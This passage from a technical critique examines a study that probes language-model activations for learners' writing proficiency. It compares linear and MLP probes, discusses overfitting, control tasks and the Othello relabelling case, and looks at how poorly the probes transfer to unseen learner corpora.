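Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan also found that linear probes became less accurate in the later layers of Qwen3-4B, while the MLP regressor stayed more accurate. They suggest that the model switches from a linear to a non-linear encoding of proficiency around layer 25.

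That is possible, but the clearest breakdown occurred on corpora left out of training. There, the linear probe increasingly predicted values below A1 or above C+, and its errors spread out sharply from about layer 27. When the researchers refitted the probe at every layer, its errors on held-out essays from the training corpora stayed fairly small throughout. (For this check they stretched or shrank each layer's predictions to run from A1 to C+, which could hide some errors of scale.)

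A simpler explanation is that the linear probe's fixed penalty suited the later layers less well. If activations get larger with depth, λ = 1 restrains the weights less, and the probe can overfit more. Tuning λ at each layer would test this, as would checking the ordinal and logistic probes. They also have flat boundaries, so they should get worse along with the linear probe if the encoding became non-linear.

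### Problems with the reported figures

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan chose the best layers using the same test essays that supplied the scores, which favours layers that scored well by chance. If eight layers were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard error of 0.013, the highest score would be almost 0.02 too high on average. The real inflation is probably smaller, because all the layers are tested on the same essays, but it could be as large as some of the gaps between probes. It also favours probes whose scores vary more between layers. Choosing the layer on a separate validation set would remove the problem.

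The results table probably also contains a copying error. For EmbeddingGemma, the ordinal and logistic rows are identical, which is very unlikely for two different probes. For Llama-Embed-Nemotron, the two rows have the same F1 figures. These are also the only two models whose mean in the table doesn't match the rows above it. The logistic figures may have overwritten the ordinal ones. EmbeddingGemma's mean implies an ordinal QWK of about 0.64, in which case the linear probe still leads for that model. Comparisons with the ordinal probe are safer on the other five models.

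Other figures are also inconsistent. The researchers report fitting 345 probes for the in-distribution test and nine times as many for the leave-one-corpus-out test, which would be 3,105, not the 2,295 they give. They report an average QWK of 0.379 on unseen corpora, but the model averages in their table have a mean of 0.359. One sentence still refers to "the three models", so some of these figures may be left over from an earlier version of the study. These inconsistencies don't change the Qwen3-8B scores, but they are a reason to recompute the results from the published code before relying on small differences.

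The results may also not apply to chat models. Because chat models predict the next word, an estimate of proficiency may be more useful in their last layers than in those of embedding models. Both the best layer and the ranking of the probes could differ.

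## Whether a better score reveals the shape of the representation

On Qwen3-8B, the MLP regressor scored 0.049 above the linear probe. It is tempting to conclude that the model encodes proficiency along a curve, and researchers often reason this way. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), which used probes to predict the positions of objects, treats a significant gap between linear and non-linear probes as a sign of non-linear representations. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) draws a practical conclusion from such gaps: where the gap is large, steering is unlikely to work even though the information is present. (Its linear measure is what the model's own output layer can read, so a concept on a perfectly straight direction that the output layer ignores would also produce a gap.)

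A better score doesn't reliably show the shape of the representation, because a linear probe can do well even when the representation is curved, and a flexible probe can score higher than a linear one when it isn't.

### Straight lines fit curves well

Suppose a model spaces four levels evenly around half a circle of radius 1, or around a complete circle. The table shows the best linear probe's predictions in each case.

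| Level | Position on half circle | Prediction | Position on ring | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 0) | 1.1 | (1, 0) | 1.5 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1.8 | (0, 1) | 1.5 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.87) | 3.2 | (−1, 0) | 3.5 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | 3.9 | (0, −1) | 3.5 |

On the half circle, the linear probe's squared errors add up to 0.10 and the levels' squared distances from their mean add up to 5, so R² is 1 − 0.10/5 = 0.98. A probe that followed the arc exactly could raise R² by only 0.02, and it would gain nothing after predictions were rounded to whole levels. The linear probe and the MLP regressor could therefore tie even if the levels lay on a curve that turns through 180 degrees.

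The ring is more worrying because the probe gives levels 1 and 2 the same prediction, yet R² is still 0.80, which many researchers would take as good evidence of a direction. With five levels, R² is 0.98 on the half circle and 0.72 on the ring. A real model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, encodes character counts along a twisting curve, yet the linear probe still reaches an R² of 0.985 on them.

### How a flexible probe can win without a curve

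An MLP probe can combine features that the model encodes separately. Hewitt and Liang (2019) found a small example in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, which compared linear and MLP probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an early language model. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP often mislabelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP picked up signs of plurality and signs of a proper noun independently, then combined them, which would mean that the resulting category came from the probe rather than from ELMo.

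Something similar could explain the scores on learner essays. Suppose a model encodes proficiency along one direction and the essay's language along others. Nearly all the Italian essays are at A2 or B1, so the safest prediction for an Italian essay is one of those two levels, even if the writing looks unusually weak or strong. The linear probe can't apply this rule, because it can only move all its Italian predictions up or down by the same amount, which leaves each level's band as wide as in every other language.

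The logistic probe can apply it, because every level has its own weight for "Italian". If t is the essay's position along the proficiency direction, the scores could be

$$\text{score}_k = k\,t + b_{k,\text{Italian}}$$

which gives each language its own cut-offs. For Italian, the probe can push the cut-off below A2 very low and the cut-off above B1 very high. An MLP can learn the same rule, but the ordinal probe can't, since its thresholds are the same for all essays.

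This would produce the ranking on Qwen3-8B, where the logistic probe ties with the MLP regressor and both score higher than the linear and ordinal probes. Straight directions and corpora with different mixes of proficiency levels would be enough, without any arc or clusters.

An MLP can also outscore a linear probe by memorising more. Even if no test essay appears in training, a probe can memorise the levels associated with a writer, exam question or corpus that appears in both sets. An MLP has more capacity for this because it has thousands of times more weights.

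### Othello and the wrong labels

A flexible probe can also outscore a linear one because the researcher's labels differ from the variable that the model uses. The best-known case is the Othello model whose board state became linearly readable after relabelling, even though the original evidence for a non-linear encoding was strong.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer model on 20 million sequences of legal Othello moves, with no description of the board. They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, while the best MLP probe was wrong on 1.7%. To check whether the MLP was working out the board by itself, they also probed a network with random weights, where the MLP's error was about 26%, hardly better than a linear probe's.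 They then edited the trained model's activations until the MLP probe predicted a different board, and the model's moves changed to suit the new board. They concluded that the model had a non-linear representation of the board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) fitted linear probes to the same model with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, slightly higher than the 98.7% the MLP probe reached with black and white labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures and attributes them to the rules of the game, under which the legality of a move depends only on which pieces belong to the player to move and which to the opponent.

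It is easy to see why the old labels needed an MLP. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the piece is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let s be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The piece is black when m and s are equal, so its colour is

$$c = m\,s$$

where 1 means black and −1 means white. No weighted sum of m and s can match this. The two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have the same midpoint as the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so any weighted sum has the same average over both. Two hidden units are enough, however:

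$$c = \max(0,\,m+s) + \max(0,\,-m-s) - 1$$

The MLP had computed colour from two features that the model encodes linearly. Its score showed that the activations contain the colours, and the intervention showed that the model uses the board state. The mistake was to infer the shape of the encoding from these results. Nanda and colleagues also changed the model's moves with vector addition. In tests that flipped a piece's colour, the average number of wrong move predictions was 2.72 without an intervention, 0.12 with the older non-linear edits and 0.10 with vector addition.

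If an MLP scores higher than a linear probe, CEFR labels being the wrong variable is at least as likely an explanation as a nonlinear representation, since the nine corpora assign the labels in different ways. A model might encode how strong an essay is for its language and task, while the label for a Portuguese student depends on the course they attended. To recover the label, a probe would have to combine the strength of the writing with signs of which corpus the essay came from, and an MLP is better at that than a linear probe.

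### Too few essays for too many weights

A linear probe could fail to find proficiency even if the model encoded it along a single direction, because the probe estimates one weight for every number in the activation, and each weight picks up some noise from the training essays.

Standard regression theory gives a rough idea of the cost. (The following figures are a calculation under simplified assumptions, not results from the study.) Suppose the level is a linear function of p activation values plus random noise with variance σ², and that the activations follow a normal distribution. Without a penalty, the estimated weights differ from the ideal ones by a random amount with covariance σ²(HᵀH)⁻¹, where H holds the training activations. Averaging the effect over new essays gives

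$$\text{excess error} = \sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}$$

With n = 4,839 training essays and p = 1,024 values per activation, the excess is 0.27 times the noise. With p = 4,096, n − p − 1 is only 742, and the excess is 5.5 times the noise.

How much a ridge penalty reduces this excess depends on the scale of the activations. Along each independent direction, ridge regression multiplies the unpenalised weight by d/(d + λ), where d is the sum of the activations' squared deviations from their mean along that direction. If every direction has a variance of 1, d is typically in the thousands, and λ = 1 lowers the excess only from 5.5 to about 5.4. If the predictable part of the level also has the same variance as the noise, the best λ is p, or 4,096, which lowers the excess to 0.57.

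| Model | Values per activation | Excess with no penalty | Excess with best penalty | Linear probe, mean QWK over layers | Ordinal probe, mean QWK over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 1.1 | 0.43 | 0.630 | 0.665 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 5.5 | 0.57 | 0.531 | 0.647 |

The last two columns show Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's results. The linear probe does about as well as the ordinal probe on the smallest model, then falls further behind as the activation vectors get longer. Both probes use a single direction, so a curved encoding in the largest model should have hurt both. The linear probe's weakness there more likely comes from poorly estimated weights than from the shape of the encoding.

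The calculation is only a rough guide. If the noise had a variance of 0.5, an excess of 5.5 times that would make the squared error about 3.3. Predicting the mean level for every essay gives an error of only 1.2, and the linear probe's error at its best layer was about 0.78. Either the penalty was effective there, or the activations vary much less in some directions than in others, which would give λ = 1 a larger effect. At other layers the probe was less protected from overfitting.

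The ordinal probe has just as many weights, so it can overfit too. Its loss flattens out for essays already well inside the right band, so the same penalty has more influence. The comparison is still useful, but this difference confounds it.

### Fits that went wrong

The number of weights is a poor guide to how an MLP will behave, and the formula for least squares doesn't apply to MLPs. On Qwen3-8B, the MLP regressor beat the linear probe despite having far more weights than there were training essays. Training starts from small random weights and adjusts them gradually, so it tends to reach simple solutions first.

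What can go wrong is the training itself. On EmbeddingGemma, the MLP regressor's best QWK was 0.415 and its average over the layers was 0.175, while the linear probe reached 0.659 and 0.610. The MLP can represent everything the linear probe can, because

$$w \cdot h = \max(0,\,w \cdot h) - \max(0,\,-w \cdot h)$$

takes only two hidden units. A solution at least as good as the linear probe's was therefore available, and training did not find it. If a comparison can be wrong by 0.24 in this direction, a lead of 0.049 in the other direction needs more support than the score alone.

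The logistic probe may have failed to converge on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B because a flat boundary could separate the training essays perfectly. In general, a flat boundary in p dimensions can separate almost any random division of n points into two groups if n is comfortably below 2p. The 4,839 training essays are fewer than 2p for Qwen3-4B (5,120) and Qwen3-8B (8,192), but not for Qwen3-0.6B (2,048). When perfect separation is possible, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and only the penalty limits their growth. The optimiser may then need many steps to converge, particularly if the activations are on very different scales.

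It also follows that a linear classifier on the two larger models could in principle memorise its training labels, even if they were assigned at random.

Stopping a logistic probe before it converges keeps its weights smaller, which acts like extra regularization. The logistic probe's lead of 0.051 over the linear probe on Qwen3-8B may therefore partly reflect a difference in regularization. More iterations could raise or lower the logistic probe's score.

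### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word one of the 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

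| Probe on ELMo | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task, but it memorised so well that the gain means very little. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units limited memorisation and barely reduced accuracy. A suitable penalty on large weights also helped, as did training on fewer sentences in the tagging task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not help consistently.

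An MLP probe sometimes does better than a linear one in these comparisons. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to predict which word each word depends on grammatically. After tuning for selectivity, the best MLP was right for 92.8% of words, compared with 91.0% for a bilinear probe, the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words. They conclude that a bilinear function cannot recover some information about sentence structure.

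*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows how a high score can mislead without this check. An MLP probe appeared to recover the colour of an object from the activations of six models, with the right answer among its top ten guesses 82–88% of the time. With shuffled labels, the same kind of probe scored 88–99%. The test inputs were new to both probes, so memorising individual answers can't explain the scores. More likely, there are so few common colours that ten guesses cover most of them.

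Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured selectivity on a larger scale, across 25 models and six languages. They trained linear ridge classifiers and MLPs with 64 hidden units to predict a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. The MLPs were slightly more accurate on dictionary forms at most depths, but the linear probes were more selective on average for both properties. In Turkish, however, the MLPs were more selective for several model families.

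Their paper still describes dictionary forms as increasingly non-linear in deeper layers, which fits poorly with this result. The control task is also very similar to the real task for dictionary forms. Each dictionary form covers only a few word forms, so a probe can get most of them right by recognising the word form, as it must in the control. The near-zero selectivity for dictionary forms may reflect the choice of control more than the models. The inflection results, with selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6, are easier to interpret.

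Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the frozen model. Its 74% accuracy on random tags would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. If the activations make it easy to recognise a word, even a good probe will score well on the control. For the same reason, ranking layers by selectivity can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. On ELMo, the linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but 5.4 points less selective.

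### A control for essays

A useful control needs random labels tied to something that recurs, such as words. Essays mostly don't recur, so if a researcher gave every learner essay its own random level, no probe could predict the random levels of new essays. The control score would be about zero for all five probes, and selectivity would roughly equal QWK.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) is a good example of how to control for position. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct direct answer. Copying activations from earlier in the reasoning succeeds more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The paper tests for this with two controls, both using the penalty chosen for the real probe. One gives all activations at a position the same random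 label. The other shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position, which preserves the success rate there but breaks any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes beat the second control, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average, where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

For learner essays, corpus could take the place of position. A researcher would shuffle the levels among the essays within each corpus, refit each probe, and subtract this control score from the probe's real score. Predicting levels from the corpus alone gives a QWK of about 0.23, so the control scores should be around that or lower. If the MLPs scored higher on the control than the linear probe did, part of their lead would come from recognising corpora.

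This control would miss the Italian problem, though. Shuffling removes any link between the quality of the writing and the level, so it also removes the effect of language-specific cut-offs. Fitting all the probes to one corpus at a time would be a better test, because no probe would have to combine corpora with different cut-offs. If the MLP's lead disappeared, those differences would be a likely cause of the original lead.

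The linear probe and the MLP regressor need a control based on errors instead of accuracy. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values ten times and reports the share of the control error that the real probe removes:

$$\text{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on real targets}}{\text{error on shuffled targets}}$$

Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, poor estimates in an overfitted linear probe multiply both errors by the same factor (6.5 for Qwen3-8B without a penalty), which cancels in their ratio. The ratio then estimates how well the probe would do with unlimited essays. That is useful for studying the encoding, but a probe with a good ratio might still be useless for grading.

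### Description length and learning curves

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that predicts the labels well reduces this number, but the total also reflects the effort needed to learn the probe.

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to calculate this. The variational method adds the cost of describing the probe's weights to the cost of the labels. The online method avoids describing the weights. For proficiency, the sender would transmit the levels of a first block of essays at a fixed cost of log₂ 5 bits each, and both sides would fit the same probe to them. The sender would then use that probe to encode the next block, refit on everything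 sent so far, and continue:

$$L = n_1 \log_2 5 \;-\; \sum_{j \ge 1}\;\sum_{i \in \text{block } j+1} \log_2 P_{j}(y_i \mid h_i)$$

where n₁ is the size of the first block and P<sub>j</sub> is the probe fitted to the first j blocks. Sending all 4,839 training levels without a probe takes about 11,200 bits, or about 10,300 if the code uses the overall share of each level. A probe has to beat the second figure to be of any use.

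Early mistakes lengthen a probe's code, so an MLP that needs thousands of essays before it predicts well can have a longer code than a logistic probe even if its final accuracy is higher. Voita and Titov found code length more stable and informative than ordinary probe scores. The linear probe and the MLP regressor don't output probabilities, so a researcher would have to assume a distribution for their errors to compute a code length. A probe also gets a short code if it learns a shortcut from a few dozen essays, such as recognising an exam task.

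A learning curve is a simpler way to use the same information. The researcher fits each probe to, say, a quarter, half and all of the training essays, and plots the test scores. If the linear probe is still improving quickly when the logistic probe has levelled off, much of the gap comes from estimation. Under the earlier assumptions, doubling the training essays to 9,678 would reduce the unpenalised excess on Qwen3-8B from 5.5 to 0.73. More essays would not remove an error caused by the wrong shape. These nine corpora contain only 6,049 essays, so the most informative part of the curve is missing.

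### A fairer comparison

The first improvement would be to standardise the activations by subtracting each component's mean over the training essays and dividing by its standard deviation. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan don't mention doing so. Activation scales can differ greatly between models. Li and Subramani found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while those in Llama-3-8B were no higher than 30 to 40. The proficiency study didn't use these models, but the scale of EmbeddingGemma's activations is worth checking because its MLP regressor trained so badly.

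However, standardising without changing the penalty could make the linear probe worse, because λ = 1 may be much too weak once every component has a variance of 1. The researcher should therefore tune the penalties after standardising, using part of the training essays.

Reducing the activations to a few principal components gives all the probes the same small input. With 50 components, the unpenalised excess is only 0.01 times the noise, and the difference between models with 1,024 and 4,096 values disappears. However, this step discards directions with little variance, and proficiency may lie in those directions. Standardising the activations first matters because one or two components can otherwise account for most of the variance in models with very large outlier values.

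Probably the cleanest way to isolate the effect of curvature is to train the MLP regressor twice, once as usual with g(x) = max(0, x) and once with g(x) = x. The second version has the same number of weights, penalty and optimiser, but it can only compute a linear function of the activation. If it scored as well as the usual version, the MLP's lead over ridge regression would not be due to curvature.

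### What a gap can show

Comparisons between layers or models may be more reliable than conclusions about shape, because the choice of probe matters little when every kind of probe gives the same ranking. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), non-linear probes were more accurate than linear ones, but both supported the same conclusions, including which model did better and at which layers accuracy rose and fell.

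If a well-tuned linear probe matches an MLP on new essays, the level is linearly readable from those activations, at least for that mix of corpora. The encoding may still be curved, as on the half circle. If the MLP still scores clearly higher after standardising, tuning and controls, the label is not a linear function of the activation. Either a curved encoding or a label that combines several straight directions would explain that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. High selectivity can make memorising unlikely, but memorising was not the problem in Othello.

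The MLP's lead of 0.049 over the linear probe on Qwen3-8B has not passed these checks. The linear probe's penalty was probably wrong for that model, and the logistic probe closes the gap without a hidden layer. The lead is therefore almost worthless as evidence for a curved manifold. It is somewhat better evidence that a single scale with the same evenly spaced cut-offs for every corpus describes the labels poorly.

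The Othello result also suggests an easy experiment. The probes could be trained to predict how far each essay is above or below the average level of its corpus, a rough equivalent of "mine" and "yours". If the linear probe then scored as well as the MLP, the original labels would probably be the cause of the gap. The new labels would remove real differences between corpora, such as the generally more advanced English of ICLE500, so they would be better for studying the encoding than for grading.

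## Whether any probe finds proficiency in an unseen corpus

All the proficiency scores compared so far come from essays in the same nine corpora that the probes trained on. The scores may therefore mostly reflect how well a probe recognises a corpus and its usual levels, and the leave-one-corpus-out test gives this explanation a good deal of support. If so, no probe has found proficiency yet, and it is too early to argue about whether it lies along a line, along an arc or in clusters.

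### The drop in scores

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan report that QWK, averaged over all models, probes and layers, fell from 0.587 on the in-distribution test to 0.379 on unseen corpora. That is a drop of 35%, though they give it as 37.9%. The length-based baseline fell less, from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes' lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, or to 0.023 using the probes' average of 0.359 from the paper's results table.

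These averages include layers that nobody would choose. With each probe at its best layer, the average on unseen corpora is about 0.44. But finding the best layer takes labelled essays from the unseen corpora, which someone grading a new exam wouldn't have.

Part of the drop comes from testing on single corpora, which have a narrower range of levels than the mixed in-distribution set. To estimate how large that part is, suppose a probe gets each corpus's average level right, spreads its predictions as widely as the true levels, and does equally well in every corpus. Its QWK on the mixed set and on single corpora are then related by

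$$1 - q_{\text{mixed}} = \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{total}}}\,(1 - q_{\text{single}})$$

The variance of the levels is 1.21 across all the essays and averages 1.01 within a corpus, a ratio of 0.83. Even a probe that transferred perfectly would fall from 0.587 to about 0.51, and the baseline would fall from 0.446 to about 0.34. The baseline scored 0.336, so it seems to have lost almost nothing in transfer, though a match this close is partly luck. The probes scored 0.13 to 0.15 below the predicted values. On these assumptions, more than half of their drop is a real failure to transfer.

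In the later layers of Qwen3-4B, where the linear probe's errors on unseen corpora spread out, the probe also came to predict all the levels about equally often. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan take this as a sign that the probes had learned the properties of particular corpora.

Poorly estimated weights could produce the same pattern. If the training activations vary little along some direction, the probe's weight there is mostly noise. In unpenalised least squares, that noise adds σ²/n to the expected squared error on similar essays, where σ² is the variance of the label noise and n is the number of training essays. But a new language may shift the activations far along that direction, and a shift of 50 standard deviations multiplies this added error by 2,500. With 5,000 training essays, this one direction would then add half as much error as the label noise. The in-distribution test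 could not reveal the problem, because its essays also vary little along that direction.

At the last layer of Qwen3-4B, the MLP regressor scored lowest on the Estonian and Arabic corpora, the only two in languages from outside the Indo-European family. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan worry that a grading system built this way would disadvantage learners of such languages. The worry is reasonable, but two corpora, one probe and one layer are weak evidence for it. In the Arabic corpus, 191 of the 209 essays are at B1 or B2, and this narrow range lowers QWK by itself. The Estonian grades are not so concentrated, but the corpus is the largest of the nine, so leaving it out of training removes 22% of the essays and 37% of those at C+.

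### No stable ranking of the probes

On the in-distribution test, the MLP classifier led on six of the seven models. That ranking disappears on unseen corpora.

| Model | Values per activation | Highest QWK at best layer | Highest mean QWK over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma | 768 | Linear, 0.468 | Linear, 0.385 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | Linear, 0.451 | Linear, 0.401 |
| E5-Large | 1,024 | Linear, 0.520 | Linear, 0.446 |
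| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | Logistic, 0.497 | MLP classifier, 0.396 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | MLP regressor, 0.512 | MLP classifier, 0.406 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | Ordinal, 0.440 | MLP classifier, 0.332 |
| Llama-Embed-Nemotron | 4,096 | MLP classifier, 0.459 | MLP classifier, 0.403 |

At the best layer, the linear probe leads on three models and each of the other probes leads on one. The highest score, 0.520, comes from linear regression on E5-Large. On that model, the MLP classifier beat the linear probe by 0.056 in-distribution but lost to it by 0.069 on unseen corpora. This reversal would be expected if the MLP's original lead came from rules that worked only for the training corpora.

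Flexible probes don't always transfer worse, however. On Qwen3-8B, the MLP regressor's lead over the linear probe grew from 0.049 to 0.135.

The linear probe performs best only on the three models whose activations have the fewest dimensions. This fits the earlier explanation that it does poorly on Qwen3-8B because its weights are poorly estimated, so the pattern probably has little to do with the shape of the encoding. Some of the gaps are also tiny, such as the linear probe's 0.001 lead over the ordinal probe on Qwen3-0.6B.

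### How a corpus gives away the level

The corpora's average levels range from 2.5 for the Italian essays to 4.1 for ICLE500. Weighted by size, these averages have a variance B of 0.20, compared with a total variance V of 1.21, so knowing only which corpus an essay comes from explains about 17% of the variance in levels. A predictor that answers with the corpus average would reach

$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2B}{V + B} = 0.28$$

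Rounding to whole levels lowers this to the 0.23 given earlier, because seven of the nine averages round to B1.

The extreme levels are even more lopsided. Of the 419 A1 essays, 314 are in Portuguese, and of the 693 C+ essays, 448 are in Estonian or English. A probe can therefore improve its training score by using features of Portuguese to predict beginner level. The German texts that Ahlers and colleagues used have a similar flaw, since a text's source often indicates its level.

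Shortcuts like these can make a probe less accurate on an unseen corpus. With ICLE500 left out, the only English essays in training come from CEFR-ASAG, where the average level is 3.2. A probe that had learned to predict that level for English essays would place the ICLE500 essays almost one level too low.

Corpus identity can't explain all of the probes' performance. A predictor that used only corpus identity would have a QWK of 0 on an unseen corpus, and the probes scored well above that.

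The probes could have transferred to new corpora by detecting length or argumentation rather than proficiency. In the Estonian exams that Allkivi studied, learners are told to write at least 30 words at A2, about 100 at B1, 140 to 180 at B2 and about 250 at C1. Exams in other countries probably also require longer and more argumentative texts from advanced learners. The baseline, which uses only length, transfers quite well, and the average probe is barely better.

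### B1 in one corpus and B1 in another

The corpora also assign levels in different ways. PEAPL2 uses the level of the learner's course. In MERLIN, trained graders rated each text, and the corpus records the exam level separately. Allkivi's Estonian texts are labelled with the level of the exam they were written for, and all of them earned at least 60% of the marks. A candidate who could have passed the C1 exam but sat the A2 exam would count as A2.

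Standards can drift even within one exam system. Allkivi's best vocabulary-based classifier was trained on exam texts from 2017–2020. When tested on texts from 2010, it recognised 98% of those at A2 but only half of those at C1. The C1 texts from 2010 averaged 156 on one index of lexical diversity, closer to the newer B2 texts (139) than to the newer C1 texts (239). The exam board had revised its C1 instructions in 2017.

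A difference in standards alone can lower QWK drastically. Suppose a probe places every Italian essay exactly one level too high. Its average squared error is 1. If its predictions were shuffled among the essays, the average would be 0.33 + 0.33 + 1 ≈ 1.65, where the first two terms are the variances of the Italian levels and of the predictions, and the 1 comes from the shift. QWK is then 1 − 1/1.65 = 0.39, about the same as the probes' average on unseen corpora. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan don't report rank correlations within each corpus, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from shifts like this.

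### Transfer between English essays

Probes have done much better on English school essays. *Activations as Features* (Chi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset with eight writing prompts (the questions or tasks set for the students). They held out one prompt at a time and fitted a separate ridge probe to each attention head's output at the final token. On Qwen3-8B, the ridge probes reached an average QWK of 0.654 on unseen prompts, while MLPs with 256 hidden units reached 0.554. Ridge probes also scored higher than MLPs on the other two models in the comparison.

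This seems to contradict the sceptic and support a single direction. Both conclusions need some qualification.

Chi and colleagues used the test essays to choose the best of 1,024 heads in Llama-2, so labels from the "unseen" prompt influenced the choice. They acknowledge that this rules out a fair comparison with earlier scoring systems. For the same reason, nobody knows how well a head chosen in advance would do.

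The gap between ridge and the MLP is also weak evidence of a linear encoding, because insufficient training is at least as likely an explanation. For the overall score on Qwen3-8B, ridge reached 0.709 and the MLP 0.689. Most of the difference came from particular traits, such as organisation (0.590 to 0.296) and conventions (0.542 to 0.325). Raters scored these two traits for only half of the prompts, so the MLPs had fewer essays to learn from. Chi and colleagues also trained the MLPs in batches of 2,048 essays, which leaves few updates per pass through a small dataset.

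Transfer should also be easier in this dataset. All the essays are in English and, as Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan note, come from similar groups of American students. Chi and colleagues rescaled the training scores to run from 0 to 1, which removes differences in scale between prompts. They also gave the model the prompt and an instruction naming the trait to assess. Removing both cut Llama-2's average from 0.652 to 0.527. The proficiency study had an instruction but no prompts, so adding the exam question would be an easy experiment.

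The school essays still differ in genre. *ICLE++* (2026) criticises this way of testing because a model that scores narrative essays has trained partly on persuasive ones, which raters judge by a different rubric. This mismatch makes a score of 0.654 more impressive, although the choice of heads may have compensated for some of it.

Fine-tuned models show a similar pattern. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested a version of Gemma-3-27B fine-tuned on 480 essays from two prompts of the TOEFL, an English exam. On 12,100 TOEFL essays from eight new prompts, the model reached a QWK of 0.702 over three broad bands, and its accuracy was stable across prompts. But within every band, the model gave higher scores to writers with European first languages than to writers with East Asian ones. First language also varies between the nine learner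 corpora, so it could mislead a probe too.

Moving to a different English exam is harder. Nguyen (2026), in *Does Continued Pretraining on a Learner Corpus Improve Automated Essay Scoring*, trained six small models on IELTS essays and then on a few FCE essays. With 50 FCE essays, every model scored 0.08 to 0.29 lower in QWK than a version trained fully on the FCE. With 200, the differences ranged from a loss of 0.09 to a gain of 0.04. When the exams were swapped, some models lost nothing even with 50 essays. Nguyen used a single random seed, so the individual figures are noisy. Still, about 200 labelled essays seem to make up for much of the difference between two exams in the same language.

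Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan set a much harder test. In five of their nine rounds, the left-out corpus is the only one in its language, so the language, tasks, writers and rating method all change at once. A low score in such a round doesn't show which change caused it.

### Grammar counts that carry across languages

*Experiments with Universal CEFR Classification* (Vajjala and Rama, 2018) gives good evidence that B1 writing in German has something in common with B1 writing in Italian, so the poor transfer probably has another explanation. Vajjala and Rama trained a classifier on the German part of MERLIN and tested it on the Italian and Czech parts. Its features were counts of short sequences of part-of-speech tags, such as noun–verb–adverb, or of grammatical relations between words, both of which use the same categories in every language.

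| Test language | Trained on the same language (weighted F1) | Trained on German (weighted F1) | Length only, trained on German (weighted F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, part-of-speech tags | 0.825 | 0.758 | 0.553 |
| Czech, grammatical relations | 0.704 | 0.653 | 0.487 |

Vajjala and Rama also report the confusion matrices for these two tests, which give a QWK of about 0.62 for Italian and 0.64 for Czech. Both are higher than the best average QWK of any probe on unseen corpora in the 2026 study. The comparison favors the grammar counts, because all three parts of MERLIN come from one project with similar tasks and a common rating scheme. But the classifier was not trained on the test language, so some signs of proficiency carry over between languages.

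But a signal in the text may be missing from a model's activations. Rama and Vajjala (2021) repeated the experiment in *Are pre-trained text representations useful for multilingual and multi-dimensional language proficiency modeling?*, adding vectors from two multilingual models that are now old, LASER and mBERT. When they trained on German and tested on the other languages, part-of-speech counts again did best on most measures. They concluded that these vectors were not useful for this kind of transfer. Fine-tuning mBERT on the German texts did not help.

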